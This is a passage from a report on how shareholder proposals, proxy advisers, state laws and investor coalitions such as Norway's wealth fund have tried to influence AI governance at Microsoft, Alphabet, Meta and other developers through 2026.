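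*Can Shareholder Proposals Hurt Shareholders?* (Matsusaka, Ozbas and Yi, 2021) found that share prices tended to rise when SEC staff let a company exclude a proposal, which suggests that investors expected the proposal to do harm. The result applies only to proposals that companies tried to exclude, and these may be worse than average.

Boards respond most clearly when shareholders reject executive pay, which is also an advisory vote. *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* (McCarthy, Sasso and Chapman, 2026) reports that companies that lost these votes consulted their shareholders intensively, and nearly all won more than 80% support the next season. Pay is unusual, though, because the vote recurs whether or not anyone files a proposal, and shareholders can vote against the directors who set it.

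None of these studies covers AI proposals. They suggest that a majority vote leads many boards to act and that a minority vote sometimes leads to more disclosure. Whether AI proposals have had either effect can only be judged case by case.

### Human rights checks at Microsoft

An earlier shareholder request for an independent report on how governments and armed forces used Microsoft's technology received 20.43% of the vote, according to PRI's *Defense Customer Use of Microsoft Technology*.

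In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) said that reviews had found no evidence that its AI or its Azure cloud had been used to harm people in Gaza. Around the start of July, shareholders filed a proposal asking Microsoft to report on its checks. On 6 August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Azure. The 2026 version of the proposal, published by the Catholic advocacy group IPJC (2026), made almost the same request.

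| What Microsoft did | When | Pressure beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud and AI services | September 2025 | The Guardian's report, staff protests, the filing |
| Opened a new reporting channel for staff and announced stronger checks before contracts | November 2025 | The same, and a vote a month away |
| Published a summary of its second review, with five follow-up steps | June 2026 | The 26% vote, a letter from rights groups, an earlier promise to share its findings |
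| Report on how well its checks work overall | Not published by October 2026 | Two filings and one vote |

The proposal probably had little to do with the decision to disable services. Microsoft explains in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* that it began its second review because of The Guardian's report. The filing came first, but it didn't reveal the misuse that the journalists found.

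There is a better case that the proposal influenced the November announcement. Microsoft sent the announcement to staff and added it to the voting materials the same day, noting in *Additional Proxy Materials (DEFA14A)* (2025) that it concerned the subject of the proposal. The company clearly wanted shareholders to see it before they voted. But one would also expect a new channel for staff complaints after staff protests, and Microsoft had dismissed four workers who took part in them. The vote may have affected the timing of the announcement more than its content.

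The June summary is harder to attribute. EFF (2026) reports that on 7 May 2026, four weeks before the summary appeared, a group of organisations including Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked Microsoft to publish its findings. Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry* (2026) mentions repeated protests by the campaign group No Azure for Apartheid. Microsoft wrote that it had heard concerns from "employees, shareholders, and members of the public". Shareholders were one influence among several, and nothing published so far shows how much each mattered.

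The filers wanted an assessment of all Microsoft's checks on customers, but the summary they got was five pages about one investigation. At least two of the five follow-up steps, the reporting channel and the stronger contract checks, repeated the November announcement. The others included closer oversight of staff who hold foreign security clearances. *Why Investors Re-Filed the HRDD Shareholder Proposal, Despite Microsoft's Summary-of-Findings Report* (2026), from Investor Advocates for Social Justice, sets out the filers' complaint about missing methods. The complaint is slightly unfair, because Microsoft disclosed that its investigators had used only the company's own business records and never opened the customer's files. But this limit supports the filers' main point, that Microsoft's checks may miss misuse it cannot see.

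A proposal can also affect the company without affecting the harm. Microsoft noted press reports that the Israeli ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud.

By contrast, a 2021 proposal at Microsoft passed with about 78% of the vote. Arjuna Capital had asked for a report on how well the company's sexual harassment policies worked, and Microsoft commissioned an outside law firm to write one. Microsoft was also facing press reports about its founder's conduct, so the vote was not the only pressure. But the company produced the specific document shareholders had requested, which is much better evidence of influence than a general improvement in the same area. GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI's risks to its business* calls such victories at Microsoft unusual.

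### Board oversight and training data at Alphabet

Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and cited it when opposing SHARE's request to write AI oversight into the Audit Committee's charter. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats this as the one case in which a proposal influenced the company that year. That is very unlikely, because SHARE's supporting statement criticised charter changes that Alphabet had made in the same month, so SHARE must have written it after the committee existed. The more likely cause is the competition-law settlement in which Alphabet had agreed, earlier in 2025, to set up a separate board committee for risk and compliance.

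The proposal had one small effect that can't be seen in a vote total, which was to get the board to explain which committees handle AI. Investors received that explanation six weeks before the vote.

The request on outside data has a longer history but less visible effect. The National Legal and Policy Center put it to Alphabet's shareholders in 2025 and 2026, and nearly a third of outside votes supported it the second time. The board opposed the request both times and still argued in 2026 that existing governance was enough.

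If Alphabet publishes more about its training data, that will be weak evidence that the proposal had an effect. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. It would be better evidence if Alphabet published something the law does not require, such as the yearly assessment of data-misuse risks that the Center proposed, especially if competitors that received no proposal did not publish one.

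The proposal for equal votes at Alphabet shows that even overwhelming outside support can achieve little. About four-fifths or more of the company's outside votes backed it in 2026, and almost as large a share did in 2025. Alphabet has kept its share structure, which the board says gives it strategic flexibility.

### The dispute over their value

McCarthy and colleagues ask whether proposals under Rule 14a-8 are "an expensive soapbox" and conclude that, outside a short list of governance topics, a proposal is "close to a dead letter". They counted 334 votes in the year to June 2026, in which 13 proposals passed. All 13 were about governance, mostly structural matters such as electing every director each year. The 170 proposals on social, environmental, pay and business matters all failed, and average support for the social ones was 9.6%.

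Some AI proposals fit this description. At Microsoft's 2025 meeting, a request for a report on censorship in generative AI won 0.69% of the vote, and founthe low result was not due to a founder's votes. All shareholders paid for the company to print and answer a request that almost none of them supported. According to ESG Dive, the SEC's plan to rescind the rule is partly meant to reduce such costs.

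Shareholder proposals cost the largest companies relatively little money. The SEC estimates the cost at roughly $49,000 a proposal, which Microsoft spent on capital projects every 13 seconds in 2025. The demand on directors' attention is a more serious problem. Directors who have to answer ten proposals may give less thought to the one that matters, and a board that gets used to defeating fringe requests may dismiss a good one.

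Filers reply that passing was rarely the aim. Investors who petitioned the SEC called the process "a practical tool for engaging companies on material risks" (*Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). A request that few investors support at first can also become standard practice. Few supported requiring directors to win a majority of votes when filers first proposed it in the early 2000s, but most large American companies adopted the rule within several years. However, investors of all kinds backed that request, and support for AI proposals has so far fallen.

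Vote counts also leave out proposals that filers withdraw in exchange for a commitment, such as the National Legal and Policy Center's proposal at Microsoft on the right to file. McCarthy and colleagues' 0-for-170 record therefore understates what filers achieve. But counting every withdrawal as a success would overstate what they achieve, because a company may promise only what it had already planned to do. A withdrawn proposal needs the same scrutiny as a defeated one, and its effect is often harder to judge because the agreement may be private.

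The critics are right that proposals in the AI cases so far have not visibly changed what a developer builds or whom it sells to, but some proposals have, as the filers say, drawn out information and probably affected when companies announced changes. That may be worth $49,000 to a shareholder who wants to know how a board oversees AI, but a shareholder who wants a developer to stop a profitable activity has little reason to expect a proposal to achieve it.

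## Proxy advisers' AI policies and the political campaign against them

ISS, the largest proxy adviser, told its clients to support the AI shareholder proposal that went on to win the most outside votes at Alphabet in 2026. Republican officials argue that ISS and its rival Glass Lewis steer corporate votes for political ends, and they have tried to weaken both firms with laws, lawsuits and investigations. Starting in September 2027, Glass Lewis plans to stop issuing one standard recommendation for each vote.

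### From a policy to a vote

An adviser publishes voting guidelines in the autumn or early winter for the next year's meetings. Its analysts then read each company's proxy statement, apply the guidelines and send clients a report recommending how to vote on each item. Glass Lewis covers more than 30,000 meetings a year and in most markets delivers its reports about three weeks before the meeting. Its report for Alphabet's meeting of 5 June 2026 would have come out in mid-May, so a filer who wanted to influence it had about three weeks after the company published its proxy statement.

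Some clients adopt the adviser's standard "house" or "benchmark" policy. Others pick a themed policy, such as one for sustainable investors, or write their own. By October 2025 most Glass Lewis clients used a custom or themed policy, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Glass Lewis Elaborates on Policy Shift* (2025). The adviser's software fills in each client's ballot under the chosen policy and submits it before the deadline unless the client intervenes. Critics call this "robovoting". Clients can reserve certain votes for their own staff, and the largest managers have dedicated teams for this.

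The adviser may therefore recommend voting against a proposal and still cast some clients' votes for it. For example, a pension fund might set the software to support every request for a human rights report, regardless of the adviser's own policy.

### How much the recommendations matter

Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) compares average support for shareholder proposals at about 3,000 American companies, depending on what ISS recommended.

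| Type of proposal | ISS in favour | ISS against |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 33% | 14% |
| Social | 34% | 10% |
| Governance | 41% | 17% |
| From opponents of ESG | 24% | 3% |

Cooley warns that these gaps show correlation, not causation. ISS analysts and investors read the same proposals, and a clear request about a real problem would win more votes than a vague one even without proxy advisers. Suppose that, without ISS, good social proposals would win 29% of the vote and poor ones 15%. If ISS backed the good ones and opposed the poor ones, and each recommendation moved the result by five points, the averages would be 34% and 10%, as in the table. Reversing ISS's recommendation on a proposal would then change its vote by only 10 points, although the gap between the averages is 24.

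As a rough check, the table below lists ISS's recommendations on the AI proposals, as reported by Westcott, and the estimated support among shareholders other than the founders.

| Proposal in 2026 | ISS | Official result | Excluding founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: outside data | For | 10.2% | 33% |
| Alphabet: outside data | For | 12.3% | 31% |
| Alphabet: AI misinformation | Against | 9.3% | 24% |
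| Alphabet: surveillance and censorship | Against | 6% | 15% |
| Alphabet: AI oversight in Audit Committee charter | Against | 3.7% | 10% |

Outside support for the three Alphabet proposals that ISS opposed ranged from 10% to 24%. That 14-point spread is about twice the gap in support between the misinformation proposal and the one ISS backed. A proposal's content apparently mattered at least as much as ISS's recommendation, though four proposals at one company are too few to be sure.

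Votes on directors and pay also suggest that the advisers have limited power. ISS opposed 36% of director candidates at companies that have gone public since 2016, but candidates at these companies still averaged nearly 93% support. Cooley attributes this to concentrated ownership and to investors' patience with new companies, both of which would help the directors of SpaceX and Anthropic. Exxon Mobil's 2026 proposal to move to Texas won 71% support, although ISS and Glass Lewis both opposed it. The gap in shareholder support between executive pay plans ISS supported and those it opposed at technology companies shrank from 26 percentage points in 2025 to 22 in 2026.

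An adviser's influence can also be missing from vote totals, because a company may settle with shareholders before the vote. In 2026 Trillium and New York State's pension fund each withdrew an environmental proposal at the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club before the meeting. Westcott thinks they probably reached agreements with the company after ISS recommended voting for both proposals. A company has a reason to settle if it expects some of ISS's clients to vote against it.

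### What the advisers look for on AI

Glass Lewis sees growing expectations that boards will set up an internal framework for overseeing AI. In its account of the 2026 votes, investors let a board choose how to divide the work as long as the company can show that it manages the material risks. They are reluctant to override the board unless a filer has identified a clear problem and offers a sensible solution. The solution in SHARE's proposal at Alphabet was weak because of the committee it chose.

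ISS's recommendations suggest a similar preference for disclosure. The outside-data proposals it supported asked only for a yearly report. In 2026, it backed four climate proposals, mostly mild ones such as requests to disclose emissions or any plans to reduce them. The misinformation proposal fits this pattern less well, because it too asked mainly for information.

In 2026 ISS also stopped generally supporting proposals on human rights, climate change, diversity and political contributions, and began to judge them case by case. The human rights category matters most for AI because it covers requests like the one at Microsoft about misuse by armed forces. Westcott thinks the new wording only described what ISS was already doing. ISS had supported 68% of environmental and social proposals in 2021 but only 10% in 2025.

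Neither adviser's recent conduct gives much hope to investors who want to remove directors over AI. In 2026 ISS supported all four Amazon directors whom SOC Investment Group opposed, and it gave little support to Majority Action's campaign against directors of electricity companies. An AI failure that had cost shareholders a lot of money would be a much stronger reason to oppose a director, but neither campaign involved one.

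Glass Lewis has been firmer about shareholders' right to file proposals. Its 2026 guidelines call that right "critical to the proper functioning of our system of corporate governance", as quoted in Cooley's *Glass Lewis Issues 2026 US Benchmark Policy Guidelines* (2025). It may recommend voting against governance committee members if a company amends its bylaws to restrict proposals or shareholder suits, according to Paul, Weiss' *Glass Lewis Releases 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*. Investors have voted against directors over such restrictions. At Service Corporation International, a Texas funeral company that had limited shareholder suits, 57% of votes went against the governance committee chair in 2026. SpaceX has stricter limits, but it adopted them before it listed, and Musk's votes would protect its directors anyway.

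### State laws and lawsuits

Republican complaints about the advisers began well before AI proposals were common. In August 2023 the House Judiciary Committee accused ISS and Glass Lewis of colluding with investors to force companies to cut emissions. It later issued reports describing a "climate cartel" and held a hearing on the advisers in June 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026).

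In 2025, Texas passed SB 2337, which requires advisers to publish a financial justification when their recommendations take sustainability into account. ISS and Glass Lewis sued. On 29 August 2025, a federal judge blocked the state from enforcing the law against them and set a trial for February 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Glass Lewis Announces End To Benchmark Recommendations* (2025). The case was still ongoing in mid-2026.

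More than a dozen other states have pursued similar laws. Most of their bills would make an adviser disclose a written financial analysis when it recommends voting against the board. Federal judges blocked the laws in Indiana and Kansas, which were due to take effect on 1 July 2026, and the advisers are challenging Kentucky's. The Kansas judge objected to viewpoint discrimination, according to the title of Law360's *Kan. Proxy Adviser Law Blocked For Viewpoint Discrimination*. An adviser that agreed with the board would not have had to disclose an analysis, so these laws would have made it easier to side with managers than to oppose them.

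The Texas ruling protects only ISS and Glass Lewis. As You Sow, which also offers a voting policy to investors, told subscribers in August 2025 that it would temporarily support management on every item at companies based or incorporated in Texas. If that policy is still in force at SpaceX's first annual meeting, As You Sow's subscribers will vote as Musk's board recommends, even though As You Sow files AI proposals at other companies. Egan-Jones, another small adviser, added disclosures to its reports to comply with the Indiana, Kansas and Kentucky laws.

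The attorneys general of Florida, Texas, Nebraska, Iowa and West Virginia have each sued ISS under antitrust or consumer protection law since late 2025. They accuse it of putting sustainability ahead of investors' returns. No court had ruled on the accusations when Morrison Foerster reviewed the cases in August 2026.

### Federal action

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reportedly opened an investigation in November 2025 into whether the two advisers compete unfairly. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that told the SEC, the FTC and the Justice and Labor Departments to examine the advisers' conflicts of interest, methods and coordination with investors.

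On 5 August 2026, the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter telling ISS that it had no plans to challenge the firm's business under antitrust law. ISS had promised to stay out of companies' operations, but it now also advises companies on executive pay and governance (Godoy, 2026, *US Justice Department raises antitrust concerns over proxy advisers*). The department also noted that ISS and Glass Lewis control more than 90% of the market. The withdrawal makes a future case easier to bring but is not itself an accusation.

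The SEC has subpoenaed ISS for records of how its clients voted. In September, ISS asked a federal court in Pennsylvania to block the subpoena, which it said covered millions of lines of data (ISS STOXX, *ISS Challenges Unconstitutional SEC Request for Client Voting Information*, 2026). The judge seemed reluctant to block it at a hearing in late October, according to Law360's *Judge Seems Unswayed By Fears SEC Seeks 'Enemies List'*. No ruling had been reported by early December. If the SEC gets the records, some investors may become warier of supporting proposals that the administration dislikes, even if the agency never acts on what it finds.

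At the start of December the SEC also told fund managers that they do not have to vote. Its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* says that a manager and an index fund can agree, with the client's informed consent, that the manager will cast no votes, will only abstain, or will vote only on certain matters such as mergers. The SEC also described "mirror voting", in which a fund divides its votes in the same proportions as other shareholders, and "pass-through voting", in which the fund's own investors choose a policy (Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*).

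This guidance could raise support for AI proposals, because the largest index managers usually vote against them. Microsoft's human rights proposal won 26.3% in 2025. If index funds cast a fifth of those votes, all against, then support would have been about 33% had they abstained. Mirror voting would have a different effect at companies with a controlling founder, such as Meta, where a fund that mirrored all the other votes would mostly be copying Zuckerberg's.

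Vanguard's pass-through voting programme had 507,000 investors with $151 billion by July 2026, up from 82,000 with $9 billion a year earlier. Investors holding 38% of the assets chose to follow the company's board, and those holding 28% chose Vanguard's own policy. Neither choice is likely to help AI proposals, which boards nearly always oppose and which Vanguard's funds have seldom supported.

### Whether the criticism is fair

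Critics say the advisers have too much power and too little accountability. Atkins, the SEC's chairman, complained on 3 December that a small group of firms had gained outsized influence over companies without owning any shares (EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026)). If an adviser misjudges an AI proposal and the company later suffers, the fund that followed the advice loses money, but the adviser has no direct loss.

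Conservative filers also accuse the advisers of political bias. In *Top Proxy Advisor to End Its (Left-Wing) Shareholder Recommendations*, the National Legal and Policy Center complains that Glass Lewis almost never supports its proposals. But the charge is out of date for ISS, which had sharply cut its support for environmental and social proposals before the five states sued. The Center filed the AI proposals that ISS backed in 2026.

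Defenders reply that investors choose to buy the advice and can ignore it. An index fund that holds shares in 3,000 companies, each with ten items on the ballot, makes 30,000 voting decisions a year, most of them in spring. Few funds could afford to research them all, and many that didn't would probably vote with the board by default. A fund manager also remains legally responsible for the votes it casts, whoever advised it.

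That defence is convincing on price and convenience but does not address the complaint about conflicts of interest. ISS earns money from companies on whose shareholder votes it advises, and Glass Lewis has more than 2,300 corporate clients. An investor considering an adviser's recommendation on Microsoft or Alphabet should want to know whether that company also pays the adviser. Rules requiring prominent disclosure of such payments would address this conflict more directly than laws that burden only recommendations against the board.

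### If the common recommendation disappears

Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that it would drop its house recommendations in 2027, after Republican criticism of its stance on diversity and the environment. It said that "a single perspective is no longer sufficient", according to The Irish Times' *Glass Lewis to end benchmark voting recommendations on proxy issues* (2025). It has since postponed the change from January to September 2027. Meridian Compensation Partners' *Glass Lewis Ending Benchmark Vote Recommendations Next Fall* (2026) describes the four sets of recommendations that will replace them and predicts who will use each:

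- Business Fundamentals applies governance standards flexibly where shareholder returns have been strong. Investors who vote mainly to meet their legal duties are the likely users.
- Foundational Governance concentrates on core governance standards and should appeal to American index funds and public pension funds.
- Global Stewardship also scrutinises sustainability risks that are financially material. Its main users will probably be global asset managers.
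- Sustainability Focused covers risks that may become material later, and is meant for investors with an interest in sustainability.

Meridian expects Glass Lewis's four perspectives to agree on most governance and pay questions but to differ on environmental and social ones, which include most AI proposals. A proposal about catastrophic risk would fit best under the Sustainability Focused perspective. Goodwin's *Glass Lewis Announces Multi Perspective Framework* (2026) explains that this perspective also considers risks across an investor's whole portfolio. A disaster at one AI developer could hurt every other company a pension fund owns. But Meridian thinks this perspective will have negligible influence on American votes on pay and directors, and there is little reason to expect much more influence on AI votes.

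Alphabet, Amazon and Meta hold their meetings in spring, so Glass Lewis will still give a house recommendation on their 2027 ballots. Microsoft's December 2027 meeting should be the first at a large AI developer under the new system.

ISS has launched a research service without voting recommendations, according to Governance Intelligence's *Glass Lewis to ditch ‘benchmark’ or ‘house’ policies from 2027* (2025), but it was still giving recommendations in 2026. If it continues after Glass Lewis drops its house policy, ISS will be the only large firm offering standard recommendations to investors who want them. The campaign against the two firms' power could therefore increase the power of ISS, the larger of the two.

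If ISS stopped as well, results would become harder to predict. In *Glass Lewis To End Benchmark Proxy Voting Policy*, Breheny, Fox and colleagues (2025) already expect this from Glass Lewis's change alone. Filers of the outside-data proposal would lose a valuable endorsement. Those who file proposals on misinformation or board oversight would no longer face ISS's opposition, assuming it would otherwise have kept its 2026 positions.

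Fund managers could also use AI models to read ballots in-house, which would weaken the argument that only a specialist firm can afford the work. But managers who gave the same model similar instructions might all vote the same way, and outsiders would have no published policy to read. Some managers would also use a model made by Alphabet or Anthropic to decide how to vote on that company's ballot.

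Without a common recommendation, a filer would have to persuade investors one at a time. This favours filers such as large pension funds, which already have contacts at other institutions, over a small congregation or advocacy group. The best time to approach investors would be before they write their voting policies for the year, and the first to approach would be those that make their own decisions, such as sovereign funds.

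## Joint investor engagement and sovereign fund expectations on AI

Norway's sovereign fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and decides for itself how to vote on AI proposals. At Alphabet in 2026, it disagreed with the proxy adviser ISS on three of the four AI proposals for which both positions are known. The fund also talks to companies in private, and dozens of other investors do so jointly. Microsoft has been willing to talk to these investors about AI, but the other large American developers mostly have not.

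### How engagement runs

Investors first choose which companies to engage, often from a ranking. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that scores companies on social goals, assesses 200 technology companies, and its investor coalition on AI picks targets from that list. The investors then agree on what to request. A request that an outsider can check, such as publishing a policy, is easier to follow up than a request to "take AI risk seriously".

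A small group of investors usually approaches each company through its investor relations staff. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) says these staff know what the company has published and can bring in specialists, but can also keep investors away from the people who do the work.

In practice, a company has until the last day for filing shareholder proposals to answer an investor's concerns. An investor who has no answer by then can file a proposal or announce how it will vote. The British pension investor Railpen announced its vote in *PRE-declaration* (2026), which backed the request for Meta to publish vote results by share class. The next steps are voting against directors and selling the shares.

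According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Our voting*, the Norwegian fund publishes its votes five days before a meeting when it can, and explains any vote against the board. Five days leaves campaigners little time to use the announcement. The fund says it does not intend to influence other shareholders.

### What the Norwegian fund expects

Norges Bank Investment Management, part of Norway's central bank, invests the state's oil and gas wealth, about $2.3 trillion, in some 7,200 companies. In August 2023 it told them what it expected of them on AI. *Responsible artificial intelligence*, by Tangen and Smith Ihenacho, holds the board accountable for how a company develops and uses AI, and calls for directors with enough expertise for the risks involved.

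Tangen, the chief executive of Norway's wealth fund, and Smith Ihenacho, its governance chief, also expect a company to be able to explain how it designed, trained and tested its AI systems. It should give trusted third parties, such as auditors and regulators, enough information to verify them. Independent checks and regular audits should cover the company's risk management as well as the AI itself. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho support comprehensive regulation because they think safer innovation and predictable markets would benefit a long-term investor. A year later, Smith Ihenacho said that boards still had a lot to learn, according to Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway’s wealth fund says* (2024).

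The fund's large stakes give it little voting power. According to HoldingsIntel, it held $26.4 billion of Alphabet's non-voting Class C shares in mid-2026. Its voting Class A shares made up 3.27% of its reported American portfolio at the end of 2025, according to 13Foresight's *GOOGL — ALPHABET INC*. That comes to roughly $31 billion and 0.7% of Alphabet's votes. If the fund owned 1.5% of SpaceX, its average stake across all listed companies, it would have only half the stake that SpaceX's bylaws require to file a shareholder proposal.

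### How the fund has voted on AI

The table draws on the records that Norges Bank Investment Management publishes for each meeting. The boards opposed every one of these proposals.

| Meeting | Request | Fund's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Dec 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | For |
| Microsoft, Dec 2024 | Report on sources of AI data | Against |
| Microsoft, Dec 2024 | Report on AI tools for oil and gas | Against |
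| Amazon, May 2026 | Report on data centres and climate goals | Against |
| Meta, May 2026 | Report on outside data used for AI | Against |
| Palantir, June 2026 | Outside assessment of human rights due diligence | For |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on customer data and government use | For |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Outside assessment of AI misinformation | For |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | AI oversight in Audit Committee charter | Against |
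| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on outside data used for AI | Against |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on data centres and climate goals | Against |

ISS and the Norwegian fund took opposite sides on the customer data, misinformation and outside-data requests at Alphabet, so a filer who fails to persuade one may still persuade the other.

The fund publishes standard paragraphs to explain its votes. When it supports a proposal, it says that it will consider doing so where a company's disclosure does not meet its needs as a financial investor. When it opposes one, it usually says that the company does not appear to have "significant gaps" in how it manages or reports the risk. It used the same opposing paragraph for SHARE's proposal on the Audit Committee and for proposals on water and immigration policy. The fund may have agreed that Alphabet's board should oversee AI and disliked only the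 choice of committee, but readers cannot tell from this explanation. The fund votes on about 110,000 resolutions a year and can hardly write a new explanation for each, but a few sentences on its largest holdings would give boards much more information.

Norges Bank Investment Management has not used votes on directors to press AI developers over AI. In 2026 it supported every director at Alphabet, Amazon and Palantir. At Meta it opposed John Elkann's reappointment, according to The Next Web's *Norway’s $2.3 trillion wealth fund objects to John Elkann’s reappointment*. The reason it gave in its voting record was the time that directors need to give the job. At Microsoft in 2024, it voted against Satya Nadella because he is both chairman and chief executive.

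Campaigners have noticed the same restraint on climate. The Norwegian group Future in Our Hands examined 23 priority votes at 12 oil and gas companies in 2025 and found that the fund had used a director vote to show disapproval in only three, according to ESG News' *Norway Wealth Fund Faces NGO Scrutiny Over Climate Voting Record*.

ThePrint's *$2.3 trillion Norway fund backs human rights review* (2026) called the fund "increasingly political" after it backed all three shareholder proposals at Palantir. The fund's wider voting record gives little support for that description. IPE (2026) reported that in 2025 the fund sided with boards on 94% of resolutions and backed 73 sustainability proposals, down from 160 the year before.

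### Political limits in Norway

Until November 2025, Norway's sovereign wealth fund could exclude a company on ethical grounds, usually on the advice of an independent Council on Ethics. Parliament then suspended the practice while a committee reviewed the rules. Chief Investment Officer's *Norway Pension Giant’s ‘Ethical’ Investment Policy Placed on Hold by Parliament* quotes Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg as saying that Norway needed to balance the principles the fund was meant to uphold.

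Temporary guidelines replaced the old ones on 7 November, according to the finance ministry's letter *Midlertidige endringer av det etiske rammeverket mv. for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (Finansdepartementet, 2025). The council still investigates companies by the same criteria, but it now only passes its findings to the fund for use in engagement, according to its annual report, *Årsmelding 2025* (Etikkrådet, 2026). The fund can still vote and meet with companies, but it can no longer threaten to exclude them, at least until parliament settles on permanent rules.

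The Gjedrem review committee published its proposals in October 2026. Before excluding a company, the central bank would have to consider whether the fund could remain broadly diversified and whether the company's home country might retaliate. The committee cited American anger over the exclusion of the machinery maker Caterpillar as its example. In *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, Schjerva (2026) objects that this requirement would make the largest American technology companies "too big to exclude" and would show foreign governments that threats work.

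He is right that the rule would favour large companies, but excluding them would have been hard anyway, since Alphabet alone made up about 5% of the fund's reported American shares at the end of 2025. Under another proposed change, which may matter more to AI developers, a company would normally no longer be excluded for selling a generic product that a customer used for serious abuses. Ordinary cloud storage might well count as generic, and the shareholder proposals on human rights at Microsoft and Alphabet concern cloud services for armed forces and governments.

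### The coalition on ethical AI

The World Benchmarking Alliance launched its coalition in September 2022 with 32 investors. By November 2025 it had 64 investors managing a combined $11.3 trillion, including Amundi and Fidelity International. BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street and Norway's sovereign wealth fund are not on the members' list.

The investor coalition at first asked 44 companies only to publish a set of AI principles, and 19 of them published their first set within about eighteen months. Since February 2024 it has also asked for board-level oversight, evidence that companies apply their principles, and assessments of how AI affects human rights. Its suggested questions include whether a company's AI committee can veto a product and whether the company's red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, is effective.

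The coalition plausibly influenced those 19 companies, but its effect is hard to measure. The World Benchmarking Alliance describes a correlation between being approached by investors and publishing principles, and says some companies confirmed privately that the pressure had started or sped up their work. But OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the coalition's launch, and after that almost every large technology company had customers, staff and regulators asking about AI. Publishing principles is also the easiest concession for a company to make. The number of assessed companies with principles rose from 52 to 71 in the year to September 2024, while the share of those principles that mentioned human rights fell from 60% to 53%.

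Of the 76 companies that investors contacted, 52 responded. That count includes companies that only acknowledged a letter, so the 31 that agreed to a meeting are a better measure. Alphabet and Amazon are among the 52, but neither gave more than a cursory acknowledgement in the second phase. Meta and Nvidia are recorded as not responding. Microsoft gave investors detailed information and access to its chief responsible AI officer.

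Microsoft also made the most substantial concession. After shareholders complained that government agencies were using its products to commit human rights abuses, it hired the law firm Foley Hoag to investigate and published the findings. No other platform company in the coalition's programme has released detailed results of such an assessment. The Alliance's 2026 review of the 200 companies still found a lack of information, Sustainable Investor reported. Other companies rejected the premise, including one chip company that told investors its job was to make chips efficient, fast and reliable for the people who develop the algorithms.

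PRI, the investor network, plays a supporting role. It gave the coalition its human rights award in 2025 and describes the effort as engagement and advocacy. It also runs a database where investors can publicise proposals and declare their votes. PRI's entry for SHARE's proposal, *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, carries a notice that PRI is not seeking proxies and that the voting recommendations are the filers' own.

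### Letters to AI developers in 2026

In April 2026, after Alphabet's board opposed the proposal on customer data, more than 40 investors led by Zevin Asset Management wrote to ask for a meeting. They wanted to know whether Google can see how governments use its cloud and AI tools, and whether it would step in if it found misuse. Nolan (2026) reported in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* that the group managed $1.15 trillion but held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet stock, or 0.05% of the company. A coalition's total assets are therefore a poor guide to how many votes it holds. The proposal won only 6% of the vote, even with the Norwegian fund's support.

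Zevin belongs to the World Benchmarking Alliance's coalition, as do SHARE, Parnassus and Vancity, which were behind two of the other AI proposals at Alphabet that year. Whether or not the coalition planned it, its members put their requests to a shareholder vote at Alphabet, which would not discuss them.

In October 2026, SOC Investment Group asked three banks to postpone Anthropic's IPO, which went ahead a month later. On 30 November it announced shareholder proposals for the 2027 meetings of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, according to the group's *Artificial Intelligence*. SOC asks each company to disclose what its AI products earn and how much revenue it would need to earn a competitive return on its spending. Cost-focused investors could support that request as easily as pension funds could.

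### Legal limits in the United States

An investor with more than 5% of a company's voting shares can file the short Schedule 13G only if it does not try to influence control of the company. Before February 2025, investors could often press companies on environmental and social matters and still use the form, as Ropes & Gray (2025) explains. On 11 February, SEC staff narrowed eligibility. According to BCLP's *Shareholder engagement by investors may trigger requirement to convert from Schedule 13G* (2025), an investor may still explain its views and how they could affect its votes, but it risks losing the short form if it goes on to pressure management.

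An investor most endangers its eligibility to file the short-form Schedule 13G by telling a company, openly or by implication, that it will oppose the company's directors unless a policy changes. *New CDI Jeopardizes 13G Eligibility for Investors “Influencing” Through Director Votes* (2025) singles out this use of director votes. An index fund that lost eligibility would have to disclose its plans and keep updating a much longer filing while trading every day. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies. Brady, Breheny and colleagues (2025), in *Prepare for Changes to the Shareholder Engagement Process*, told companies to expect a different approach from institutions, and Cooley (2025) described the response as swift and widespread.

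The guidance mainly restrains the investors with the most votes. At Alphabet, the Norwegian fund and the Zevin group both hold far less than 5%, so they can state their demands bluntly. A manager with 7% can vote against a director, but it can't safely threaten to do so beforehand, when the threat might still influence the company.

Investors who act together also have to worry about antitrust law. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they used their stakes in competing coal producers to reduce output and raise prices. In August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. By then several managers had left climate coalitions. The asset management arms of JPMorgan and State Street quit Climate Action 100+, which presses large emitters, in February 2024, and BlackRock quit the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in January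 2025.

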